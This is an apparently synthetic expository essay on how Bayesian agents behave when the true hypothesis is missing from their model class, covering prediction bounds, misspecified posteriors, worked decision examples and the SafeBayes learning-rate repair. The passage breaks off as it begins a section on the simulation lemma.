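# Whether a Bayesian system with an incomplete set of hypotheses will still pursue its goal effectively

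## What is being asked, and what is an incomplete hypothesis class?

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a fixed set of hypotheses about the world, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. The standard guarantees for such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is hardly ever the case outside textbook problems. When none is true, the agent might predict badly, or it might predict fairly well and still fail to reach its goal.

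Abram Demski, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated these two dangers differently in *Bayesianism?*, a short blog post of 28 August 2012. He was ordinarily a firm Bayesian, who held that all uncertainty is fundamentally probabilistic and that goal-directed behaviour is fundamentally a matter of maximising utility. He had doubts because a Bayesian system needs a "model space" specified in advance, which will inevitably leave things out. He thought this would do little damage to prediction, because the system would still do its best "in some sense". But he was unsure whether the system would do its best to achieve its goal "in any strong sense". He defined neither phrase, so a good part of answering him is finding suitable definitions.

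Demski thought the question could be tested. He had been discussing experiments with Lukasz Stafiniak, with no deadline, but thought a proof might work instead, showing that particular sorts of Bayesian systems can or cannot learn behaviours that other sorts of systems can. He named model-free learning as the alternative, which learns a policy directly from feedback without predicting the world, but he did not recommend it. He noted that model-based methods had become the usual choice for complex problems, and that a system without explicit assumptions still has implicit ones.

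### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot must deliver one parcel every morning and can take either a bridge or a road. The robot knows that the road gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.5 each day. It has two hypotheses about the bridge. Under Clear, the bridge gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.9 each day; under Congested, with probability 0.3. These two hypotheses make up its hypothesis class. Its prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, is one half on each. A parcel delivered on time is worth 1 and a late one is worth 0.

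The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For the bridge that is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6, against 0.5 for the road, so the robot takes the bridge. Say that the parcel arrives late. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Lateness had probability 0.1 under Clear and 0.7 under Congested, so the posterior for Clear (its probability after the evidence) is 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. The bridge's expected value is now only 0.375, so the robot takes the road the next morning.

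A policy is a rule for what to do after every possible history. "Always take the bridge" is a policy, and so is the robot's practice of taking whichever route looks better for today's parcel. Regret is the utility a policy loses compared with a stated standard. If Clear is true, a robot that has settled on the road gets 0.5 a day when it could get 0.9, so its regret grows by 0.4 every day. Regret that keeps growing at a constant rate is called linear, and it means the agent never recovers from its error.

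If the bridge instead opens for shipping every third day, and the parcel is late on that day and on time on the other two, the robot's class is incomplete. Neither Clear nor Congested describes this pattern, because both treat the days as independent. More evidence will not help, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the probability a hypothesis already has, and the shipping timetable has a probability of zero.

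### Why the truth is usually missing

A designer who knew about the ships could add the timetable to the class, but no designer can add everything. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy, argues from the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory that an agent cannot treat all environments as equally possible, or even treat them all as possible, so it has to begin with a smaller class. There are also more specific reasons why that class will leave out the true environment.

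One reason a hypothesis class can be incomplete is limited computing power. In *Truth and AI* (2012), Demski gave the example of hidden Markov models, which represent the world as moving among a fixed number of unseen states. A learner confined to them will never learn to count or to match nested brackets, because both need a memory without a fixed limit. More generally, a learner cannot learn a true model that takes more computation than it has, and Demski thought that the true model generally does. Kosoy describes the result as a "dogmatic belief", because if every hypothesis in the class takes little computation, the agent assigns probability one to the world taking little computation.

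A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argued that a learner doesn't need to simulate a thing in order to learn it. Suppose an unknown function labels networks either with the size of their largest fully connected group or with the size of their largest group containing no connections. Both quantities are intractable to compute in general, but a learner that can choose its own test cases can tell which function it faces with a single query, by submitting a fully connected network of n points and checking whether the label is n. A reply granted the point but called such cases contrived, and said it is very unlikely that anyone will find a hypothesis class that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right about the universe, but the objection keeps some force for a narrow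 task, where the learner may only have to tell a few candidates apart.

The agent is also part of the world that it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside her environment and is smaller than it, and any exact model of it would have to include a model of herself as large as she is. The paper also mentions a solution that does not quite work, in which Emmy stores the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, which could be short, but cannot work out most of what follows from them. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs P(e | h), the probability that the hypothesis gives to what she has just seen. If she cannot compute it, she cannot raise the hypothesis's probability when it predicts well, so having it in the class does her little good.

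Other agents make the problem worse because they may be modelling the agent in turn. The extreme case in *Truth and AI* is a demon that computes the agent's forecast and then shows it whichever observation it considers least likely. If the demon were among the agent's hypotheses, that hypothesis would predict every observation correctly, its posterior would approach one, and the agent would come to expect the demon's next choice with near certainty. But the demon would then show it something else, which is a contradiction, so the demon cannot be in the class. Demski used the case to show that every hypothesis class is incomplete, though he did not consider demons a practical worry.

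In a less exotic version from Demski and Garrabrant, someone maps a road under construction while the builders look at the map and build so as to falsify it. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors when each player tries to win and can predict the other better than chance. Game theorists say that a prior has a grain of truth when it gives the true environment, including the other players, positive probability. That assumption may be unrealistic in an ordinary learning problem, but it usually doesn't lead to a contradiction. It can when players reason about each other, and the known general solution requires agents with unlimited processing power.

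A hypothesis class can also leave out concepts that nobody has when it is written. Economists speak of unawareness, which *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) defines as the case where an event cannot be described in terms of the states that the decision maker has in mind. The blogger nostalgebraist (2017), in a criticism of Bayesianism, raises the problem of new ideas and also objects that the formalism assumes anyone who has a hypothesis knows all its logical relations to every other hypothesis. People know that California cannot be a US state in 2100 unless the United States exists then, but they don't know all such relations, and they notice many of them late. Some readers answered that Bayes' rule is an ideal and was never meant as a procedure. The blogger accepts it as a norm for problems that can be stated in its terms, but denies that it gives a method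 for stating them that way.

### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) supplied the axioms of Bayesian decision theory, was broadly aware of this. His son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes the two proverbs Savage used to mark the boundary. "Look before you leap" described his own theory, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" described the opposing view. A small world is one in which it is always feasible to look first.

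According to the economist Ken Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world. Binmore explains that the axioms require only consistency, so an agent can satisfy them with inaccurate probabilities. To form a prior, the decision maker imagines each piece of information that might arrive, asks what she would then believe, and adjusts her gut feelings until her answers are consistent. In a large world nobody can finish that exercise. Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add. The axioms do not rule out the delivery robot's behaviour, because its choices are perfectly consistent even as the ships go by.

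Adding detail to a model can change which act an agent chooses. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) treats this as a fact and attributes the opposite view to Savage. On that view, a small model does no harm as long as it fairly summarizes the larger one, which Savage called the grand world. Whatever the small model leaves out is implicit in it, so spelling it out cannot change the chosen act. The robot's case goes against this view, because the best choice differs on every third day once the shipping timetable is in the model. Savage's view holds for an agent whose coarse probabilities already average correctly over the missing detail, but to average correctly the agent would have had to consider that detail.

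The boundary between small and large worlds need not be sharp. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies decision makers with limited memory and measures the size of a world by its complexity relative to their cognitive ability. As that ratio shrinks towards zero, their long-run payoffs approach those of a full Bayesian. So the same problem may be a small world for one agent and a large one for another. However, the result concerns agents that fall short of Bayesian reasoning, not full Bayesians with the wrong hypotheses.

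### Missing truth, tiny priors and too little exploration

An agent that confidently does the wrong thing may have no true hypothesis. Or it may have one that started with very little probability, or one that it stopped testing too soon. These cases look much alike from outside, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

If the class lacks the true hypothesis, the agent's prior gives that hypothesis zero probability, and the prior is called misspecified. How much this hurts depends on what the class contains instead. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that believes it is watching independent flips of a coin with some unknown bias. If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the agent's forecast settles at one half, which is wrong but is the best the class allows. If the flips come in runs of doubling length (one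 head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome it has just been seeing, which does not occur at all during the next run.

A tiny prior is a much milder problem than a prior of zero. Suppose Clear is true, the robot gives it a prior of one in a million, and the robot hears every evening whether the bridge ran on time, whichever route it took itself. Each punctual day triples the odds on Clear, and each late day divides them by seven. At the rates Clear implies, the odds become even after about two and a half weeks. With a prior of one in a trillion, that would take about five weeks. Because the delay grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks, the definition of a grain of truth can allow any prior above zero. The delay can still be fatal if the robot has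 to make an irreversible choice in the first week.

Without the evening reports, a third problem can appear even when the true hypothesis, Clear, is in the robot's class with its original prior of one half. If the first day is late, which has a chance of one in ten, the robot switches to the road, learns nothing more about the bridge, and stays on the road for good. A robot that also cared about future parcels would try the bridge a few more times, though if it discounts the future it may still give up too early. This is compatible with the theorem that a Bayesian's predictions come to match reality when the prior has a grain of truth, because that theorem covers the events that occur under the policy the agent actually follows. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that the agent can remain wrong about what would have happened under another policy.

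More data overcomes a tiny prior on the true hypothesis, and more experimentation prevents the agent from settling too early, but neither adds a missing hypothesis to the class. These problems can also combine, as when an agent with no true hypothesis acts on a false one and so never makes the observations that would have counted against it.

### What "effectively" could mean

Whether the robot pursues its goal effectively depends on what we compare it with. The most demanding standard is an agent that knows the truth. When ships come every third day, such an agent takes the bridge on the two open days and the road on the third, and delivers an average of 2.5 out of every three parcels on time.

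A more modest standard is to do as well as the best of the policies that would each be optimal if some hypothesis in the class were true. The optimal policy under Clear is always to take the bridge, which delivers 2 in three, and under Congested it is always to take the road, which delivers 1.5. The robot therefore has to deliver 2 to meet this standard.

If the robot starts work the day after the ships have passed, it has two punctual days, which raise its probability for Clear to 0.9, and then a late one, which lowers it to about 0.56. The bridge is still worth about 0.64, so the robot keeps using it. Each further cycle multiplies the odds on Clear by 9/7, and the robot never leaves the bridge. It matches the best policy its class can offer, so it has no regret by that standard, but it loses half a parcel every three days compared with an agent that knows the timetable. If the robot starts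 on a shipping day, it is late at once, switches to the road, and does worse than both the best policy its class can offer and the agent that knows the timetable.

The remaining possibility is to name a set of policies and ask whether the agent does as well as the best of them. The answer depends on which policies are in the set. The robot does well enough on either starting day if the set contains only "always take the road", but it fails if the set contains all policies that repeat every three days, because one of them is the policy of the agent that knows the timetable. A commenter on the forum version of the relevant chapter, *Embedded World-Models*, objected that theorists tend to define the ideal agent as one that searches a set of practical strategies and follows the best, when the search itself usually takes too much computation to belong to the set. An engineer may therefore learn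 little about any agent that can run from a guarantee for that ideal agent.

An agent can lack the true hypothesis and still act optimally, provided that its errors do not affect the choice it faces. "Bridge, bridge, road", started on the right day, is optimal for the robot, even though it contains nothing about the river, the ships or the robot itself. Another commenter therefore went too far in defending the demanding standard. The commenter cited the Conant–Ashby theorem, under which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and concluded that an agent whose model does not match the world exactly will act sub-optimally.

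*Bayesianism?* does not settle on one of these standards. The proof that Demski suggested would compare Bayesian systems with a stated set to determine whether they fail to learn behaviours that other learners acquire. This test is fairer than comparison with an agent that knows the truth, because any learner with an incomplete class may fail that comparison. It is also harder to pass than the in-class standard, because another learner may find a policy that no hypothesis in the Bayesian's class would favour.

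## How well does a Bayesian predict when the truth is missing from its hypotheses?

Demski expected a Bayesian system with an incomplete hypothesis class to still make reasonable predictions "in some sense". A theorem with a very short proof supports him. It limits how much worse the Bayesian can predict than any one of its hypotheses on every possible sequence of observations, whatever produced it.

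### A bound that holds for every sequence

The theorem concerns log loss, which is −log p for a forecaster that gave probability p to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms the loss is measured in bits, so the loss is 1 bit for an outcome given probability 1/2 and 3 bits for one given probability 1/8. A forecaster's total loss over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, because multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms.

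At each step, a Bayesian's forecast is the average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current posteriors. When we multiply these forecasts together, the updating cancels out and leaves an average with the original prior weights, which is why statisticians call such a forecaster a mixture. If hypothesis i has prior wᵢ and gives the sequence x the probability hᵢ(x), the mixture gives x the probability

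M(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term wₖhₖ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log hₖ(x) + log(1/wₖ)

The Bayesian's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis k by at most log(1/wₖ), where wₖ is the prior probability of hypothesis k. With eight equally likely hypotheses, the Bayesian loses at most 3 bits more than the best of them, however many observations it makes. Over a million observations, that averages at most three millionths of a bit per observation.

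In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) prove the bound for individual sequences. In *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2020) derives it for data from an arbitrary source and says that it "may take some time to assimilate", because the constant depends only on the prior, not on the source. The bound holds for any source because a hypothesis gains posterior weight exactly as fast as it outpredicts the mixture. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of 1/8 can double it only three times before it reaches one, and from then on the mixture makes the same predictions as that hypothesis.

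The bound also covers an infinite list of hypotheses, as long as each has a positive prior. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) gives the example of assigning the kth hypothesis a prior of 1/(k(k+1)). With these priors, the excess over the thousandth hypothesis is at most about 20 bits. But in a continuous range of hypotheses, such as all possible biases of a coin, each one has a prior of zero, so the bound is infinite. For a coin with a uniform prior over its bias, a separate calculation shows that the excess over the best bias is at most log₂(n + 1) bits after n flips. This limit grows with n, but the average excess per flip still goes to zero.

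A Bayesian can do much worse with a larger class of hypotheses, as Ryabko showed with a contrived example. Take all the sequences that are typical of a coin landing heads a third of the time. For each sequence, the class has one hypothesis, which gives heads probability 1/3 while the observations match that sequence and predicts a third symbol with certainty once they don't. On its own sequence, each hypothesis loses about 0.92 bits per observation. Spreading a prior over so many sequences adds roughly another 0.92 bits per observation to the Bayesian's loss, so it loses more than it would by giving all three symbols equal probability. A forecaster could avoid the extra loss by always giving heads probability 1/3, but no hypothesis in the class does that. Ryabko notes that other standard ways of combining the hypotheses seem to fail here too, so the problem comes from the class as much as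 from Bayes' rule. The example does not affect a Bayesian with a finite or listable set of hypotheses.

### Which hypothesis the agent ends up believing

The bound limits the agent's losses but doesn't determine what it comes to believe. For independent observations from a fixed source, the standard result is from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain technical conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the best-fitting hypotheses, those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models with infinitely many parameters and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

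Suppose a coin is fair and the agent has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.6. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the two divergences are

for 0.2: ½ ln(0.5/0.2) + ½ ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223

for 0.6: ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

So 0.6 fits better. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds on 0.6 by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds and sees fifty heads and fifty tails, the odds on 0.6 are over 600 million to one. The agent is almost certain of a false hypothesis, and further flips will make it more certain.

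Something similar happens with more realistic models. The neuroscience paper *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compares several models of how neurons are wired together, using a simulated wiring diagram produced by one of them. When the researchers removed that model from the set, the posterior concentrated on one or two of the others, apparently those most similar to the missing model, rather than spreading evenly. The models that ended with zero probability were almost all among the least similar. The researchers took this as a reason to trust such rejections even when the true model is absent. That seems fair, but the winner's high posterior was not evidence that it was true.

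When several hypotheses fit equally well, the posterior need not settle. Berk gave an example in which it never converges, and a fair coin shows how this can happen when the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.7. Every head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3 and every tail divides them by the same number, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. After ten thousand flips that difference is typically around a hundred, enough to make the agent practically certain of whichever hypothesis is ahead. Which one is ahead will keep changing forever, but the mixture's total loss always stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's.

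An agent's actions can affect which hypothesis fits best. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends Berk's result to this case.

### The best hypothesis may be a poor one

The bound compares the Bayesian's loss with that of its own hypotheses, so it ensures good predictions only if one of those hypotheses predicts well. Suppose the delivery robot hears every evening whether the bridge ran on time, and ships close the bridge every third day. Over three days, Clear loses 0.15 bits on each open day and 3.32 bits on the day the bridge is closed, about 3.6 bits in total. Congested loses about 4.0. The robot's total loss stays within one bit of Clear's forever, as the theorem guarantees. But a forecaster that knew nothing and gave each outcome a probability of 1/2 every day would lose only 3 bits in three days, and one that knew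 the ships' timetable would lose none.

Even a class that contains every possible bias of a coin can fail, as it did earlier on the runs of doubling length. The forecaster in that example was using Laplace's rule, which Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. With all biases equally likely at the start, the rule gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) after h heads in N flips. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* observes that the forecast is wrong for a longer period in each run, and the formula gives the exact figures:

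| Run just finished | Probability that the next flip is the same | Length of the next run | Flips in it before the forecast reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 0.667 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 tails | 0.647 | 16 | 5 |
| 16 heads | 0.667 | 32 | 11 |
| 32 tails | 0.662 | 64 | 21 |
| 64 heads | 0.667 | 128 | 43 |

The forecast favours the wrong outcome for about a third of every run, and since each run is twice as long as the last, the periods of error double too. Berk's theorem does not help here because there is no fixed source for the posterior to converge on. The frequency of heads moves back and forth between about one third and two thirds, and the best-fitting bias moves with it.

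However, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class, though every hypothesis in the class does badly on this sequence. At the end of the run of 64 heads, after 127 flips, the rule's total loss is about 120 bits. The best fixed bias, chosen with hindsight, would have lost 116, so the excess is well within the 7-bit bound for a uniform prior. During the next 43 flips the rule loses about 54 bits, while a forecast of one half would have lost 43. Even then, its total loss is only about 3 bits above that of the best fixed bias.

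A different class of hypotheses would do far better. A version of Laplace's rule that reset its counts at the start of every run would lose only about 23 bits over the same 127 flips. That version would have to know where the runs begin, but a Bayesian can also treat the switching points as unknown and average over them. Genewein and colleagues describe efficient methods that do this and adapt rapidly after a switch. They note that an estimator much like Laplace's rule cannot handle such data. The Bayesian updating is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the hypotheses.

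No choice of hypothesis class fully removes the problem. Ryabko restates a well-known lemma that for any forecaster of binary outcomes, there is a sequence on which it loses at least one bit per observation. The lemma uses the same trick as the demon in *Truth and AI*. If the forecaster is a Bayesian, the bound also implies that no hypothesis in its class can do much better than guessing on that sequence, because the Bayesian would otherwise have followed that hypothesis.

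A Bayesian can learn to predict well without the truth among its hypotheses if they can approximate it closely enough. Ryabko points out that a mixture over coins with rational biases learns to predict a coin with an irrational bias, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to the true bias. Similarly, a suitable mixture over processes with finite memory learns to predict every stationary process (one whose statistics do not change over time), even if its memory is unlimited. Although the truth has a prior of zero in both cases, the average loss from its absence goes to zero.

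### Confidence, calibration and a better use of the same hypotheses

A Bayesian agent can have low log loss relative to its hypothesis class and still give probabilities that never match the frequencies. The agent that has settled on 0.6 for the fair coin will expect about 600 heads in the next thousand flips and see about 500, a gap of more than six standard deviations that anyone comparing its forecasts with the results would notice. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) describes a formal version of this comparison, based on where each observation falls within its forecast distribution. These positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are right, but the paper finds that under a wrong model they may stay uneven even with unlimited data. The agent itself doesn't benefit from this warning, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another and cannot reject them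 all.

A Bayesian's stated uncertainty can also be wrong when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, that under a wrong model a 95% posterior interval need not contain the best-fitting value in 95% of repeated samples. Suppose a faulty instrument records every coin flip ten times and the agent treats the copies as separate flips. Its estimate of the coin's bias will still approach the true value, but its intervals will be about three times too narrow, and its 95% intervals will contain the true bias less than half the time.

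"Best-fitting" here also means only best by log loss. Jewson notes that log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to what happened approaches zero, so rare events can decide which hypothesis fits best. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a hypothesis that gives tails one chance in a trillion will have a higher log loss in the long run than one that gives tails a probability of 0.2, even though the first forecasts better on every flip that lands heads. The hypothesis with the lowest log loss may therefore do badly by another measure, including the agent's utility.

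Demski's remark that the system will "still do its best" overstates its performance even under log loss. For the fair coin, an average with weight 1/4 on the hypothesis 0.2 and 3/4 on 0.6 forecasts heads with probability exactly 0.5. The agent could start with those weights, but updating shifts nearly all the weight to 0.6. It then loses about 0.02 nats per flip more than necessary, or 20 nats in a thousand flips. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) identify this as a general defect of Bayesian updating with an incomplete class, because updating looks for the best single hypothesis when an average of several may predict better. A Bayesian can avoid this defect by including the averages themselves as hypotheses. According to a theorem in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008), a suitable prior over fixed averages of two hypotheses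 adds at most ½ ln(n/π) nats plus a constant to the total loss over n observations, which for a thousand flips is about 3 nats plus the constant.

Demski was therefore right in a specific sense. On the observations it receives, a Bayesian with a finite or listable class of hypotheses will have a total log loss almost as low as that of the best single hypothesis it started with. This guarantee is stronger than his wording suggests because it requires no assumptions about the world, but it is also weaker because the best single hypothesis can predict worse than guessing, and the agent may be nearly certain of it.

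## Can the hypothesis that predicts best recommend the wrong action?

A hypothesis can predict well by log loss and still lead an agent to lose utility repeatedly, because log loss and utility penalise different mistakes. This is easiest to see when the agent receives the same data whatever it does, because its bad choices then can't be due to a lack of evidence.

### A bet on a rare disaster

Suppose every round ends in outcome A, outcome B or a disaster, and an agent can bet on each round. The bet pays 1 after A or B and loses 200 after a disaster, while declining is worth 0. The agent sees the outcome whether or not it bets, and it has only two hypotheses, H1 and H2.

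| | A | B | Disaster | KL divergence from the truth | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | −1.01 |
| H1 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.014 nats | +0.80 |
| H2 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.217 nats | −1.01 |

Before seeing any data, an agent with even odds values the bet at about −0.11 and rightly declines. But H1 fits the data better, so the agent moves towards it. One A and one B together multiply the odds on H1 by about 1.6. A disaster divides them by 10, but ten ordinary rounds make up for that, and disasters come only once in a hundred rounds. After a few hundred rounds the agent is practically certain of H1. It then bets every time, expecting to gain 0.80 but losing 1.01 on average. Its regret grows linearly, and more data only make it more confident in the losing bet.

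H1 has the lower average log loss because its error, underestimating a 1% risk tenfold, concerns a rare event. H2's error about A and B adds much more to the log loss but makes no difference to the bet. Even a much smaller KL divergence would not prevent the mistake. If the disaster had a true probability of one in a million and H1 underestimated it tenfold, the divergence would be only about 1.4 millionths of a nat. With a loss of two million in a disaster, the bet's expected value would still be 0.8 under H1, but its true expected value would be about -1.

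Adding averages of the hypotheses to the class can improve forecasts, but it doesn't help with this bet. The best-fitting average of H1 and H2 puts a weight of about 0.89 on H1 and gives the disaster a probability of about 0.002, which makes the bet look worth about 0.6.

### Classifiers that were right by luck

With the disaster bet, the agent finds the best-fitting hypothesis, but acting on it leads to bad results. A Bayesian can also fail when acting on the best-fitting hypothesis would work best, because the posterior may never concentrate on it. Grünwald and Langford constructed such a case in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. The task is to label each example 0 or 1 with as few errors as possible, using one of an infinite list of classifiers.

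One classifier on the list is good and errs on 20% of examples. Suppose all the others err on 30%. They all label the easy 40% of examples correctly, and on the hard examples each is right half the time, independently of the others. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a hypothesis by a standard method that assumes it errs at the same rate on every kind of example. The true probabilities depend on the outputs of many classifiers at once, so no hypothesis in the class matches them.

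After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of having labelled them all correctly. But the list is infinite, and one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ classifiers will have done so by luck. If the prior falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, the lucky classifier has a prior penalty of about 600 bits. The good classifier has made about 200 errors, for a log loss of about 722 bits. The posterior therefore overwhelmingly favours the lucky classifier, which will err on 30% of new examples like any other bad one. As the data grow, it will start to make errors, but another lucky classifier further down the list will replace it.

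The same calculation holds for any error rate of the bad classifiers below half of 0.722, so a Bayesian can misclassify nearly 36% of examples forever when a 20% error rate was achievable. Grünwald and Langford prove that a Bayesian who averages over all the classifiers also fails if the bad ones do slightly worse than a coin toss on hard examples.

The result depends on the prior. If the prior falls as 1/k², the argument no longer works when the good classifier has a 20% error rate, though it still works when the rate is 5%. The result also requires an infinite list of classifiers, because with a finite list the posterior does settle on the best one. Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians have mostly applied their conversion method to classifiers with graded outputs, while their own classifiers output only 0 or 1. Adding mixtures of the hypotheses to the class would make the posterior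 converge, but possibly on a mixture that labels less accurately than the good classifier.

The guarantee on log loss still limits how many errors the Bayesian can make. Whenever it mislabels an example, it gave the correct label a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least one bit to its total log loss. That total is close to the good classifier's or lower. If the good classifier errs on 1% of examples, the Bayesian's long-run error rate is at most about 8%. If the good classifier errs on 20%, the limit is 72%, which is worse than random guessing.

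A different rule succeeds with the same classifiers, prior and data. It chooses the classifier c with the lowest value of

share of errors so far + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m)

where m is the number of examples and P(c) is the classifier's prior. After 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0 + 0.46, while the good one, if its prior is one half, scores about 0.20 + 0.06. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule always approaches the best error rate on the list. The data therefore contained enough information to choose well, and the Bayesian's way of weighing fit against the prior wasted it.

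### A mixture that forecasts better than its parts

The infinite list of coin-tossing classifiers is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. The paper's main simulation had fifty input variables, only four of which mattered. Every hypothesis assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but about half the data points had no noise and lay exactly at zero, and the noise in the others had twice the average variance.

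The class still contained a hypothesis with the correct weights. That hypothesis had the lowest KL divergence and the lowest squared error in the class, and it gave its own average error correctly. But until the Bayesian had seen about a hundred data points, its squared error was about three times that hypothesis's. The Bayesian put most of its posterior on hypotheses with many useless variables and overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with another fifty useless variables. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but have not proved, that it would never recover with infinitely many. When the noise really was constant, the useless variables did no harm.

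This is puzzling at first, because for any single hypothesis with noise variance σ²,

average log loss = (average squared error) / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

A hypothesis with nearly the lowest log loss must therefore have nearly the lowest squared error. The same conclusion does not follow for the Bayesian, even though its log loss was lower than that of the best hypothesis in the class. The Bayesian forecasts with a mixture, and the formula does not apply to mixtures.

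The complicated hypotheses fit the data closely and so assume very little noise. Away from zero their predictions disagree, which spreads the mixture's forecast to roughly the right width, though its centre is wrong. At zero they agree, so the forecast is narrow, which is correct because the points there have no noise. No single hypothesis can give a forecast that is narrow in one place and wide in another. The mixture's log loss improves more at the noiseless points than it worsens elsewhere, but this doesn't reduce squared error, which depends only on the centre of the forecast. An agent that needs accurate central estimates will therefore do badly despite an excellent log loss.

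Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression, because a forecaster with a low log loss can also compress the data into few bits. Hypercompression is a sign that the true hypothesis is missing. A Bayesian gives a probability of at most e⁻ᴷ to its mixture beating a hypothesis drawn from its own prior by K nats. After about ninety data points in the simulation, an event had occurred that the agent had given a probability below e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion.

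### Slower learning as a repair

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, to a power η, which they call the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by trying a range of values on the data. For each value, it adds up the average log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior before each data point. A mixture of bad hypotheses can forecast well, but this loss measures how well the hypotheses predict individually, so the method favors a learning rate at which the individual hypotheses in the posterior predict well.

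In most runs of the main simulation, SafeBayes chose a learning rate near 0.4 and needed about twice as much data as it did with constant noise to reach the same accuracy. That is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With constant noise, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Two more familiar ways of choosing the learning rate, the usual Bayesian methods and testing each value on held-out data by log loss, failed because they didn't slow learning enough. Testing on held-out data by squared error worked, presumably because the goal was to minimize squared error.

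The evidence for SafeBayes comes mainly from simulations that Grünwald and van Ommen call "very 'evilly chosen'", and they leave open how often such problems arise in real data. The theorem behind the method also relies on strong assumptions, including a limit on how much any two hypotheses may disagree about an observation, which does not hold in their regression problem. The theorem applies to an average of all the posteriors so far rather than the latest one.

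A lower learning rate cannot correct the disaster bet either. With η = 0.4, the log odds on H1 grow by about 0.08 nats a round instead of 0.20, so the agent reaches the same false certainty more slowly. Jewson explains that multiplying a loss by a constant changes how uncertain the posterior is, but not which hypothesis it favours in the long run. In the supplementary material to the 2017 journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that a lower learning rate cannot handle every problem of this kind.

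Whether the repair can work depends on how the goal relates to log loss. If the goal is to compress data, which is equivalent to achieving low log loss, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes. If the best-fitting hypothesis is also the best for the goal, as in their regression problem, a lower learning rate may help the agent find it. In the disaster bet, the best-fitting hypothesis is bad for the goal, so the agent needs different hypotheses or a different way of scoring them.

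### When a nearly true hypothesis is good enough

An incomplete class does little harm if one of its hypotheses is close enough to the truth and the agent comes to believe it. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), concerns what "close enough" requires.

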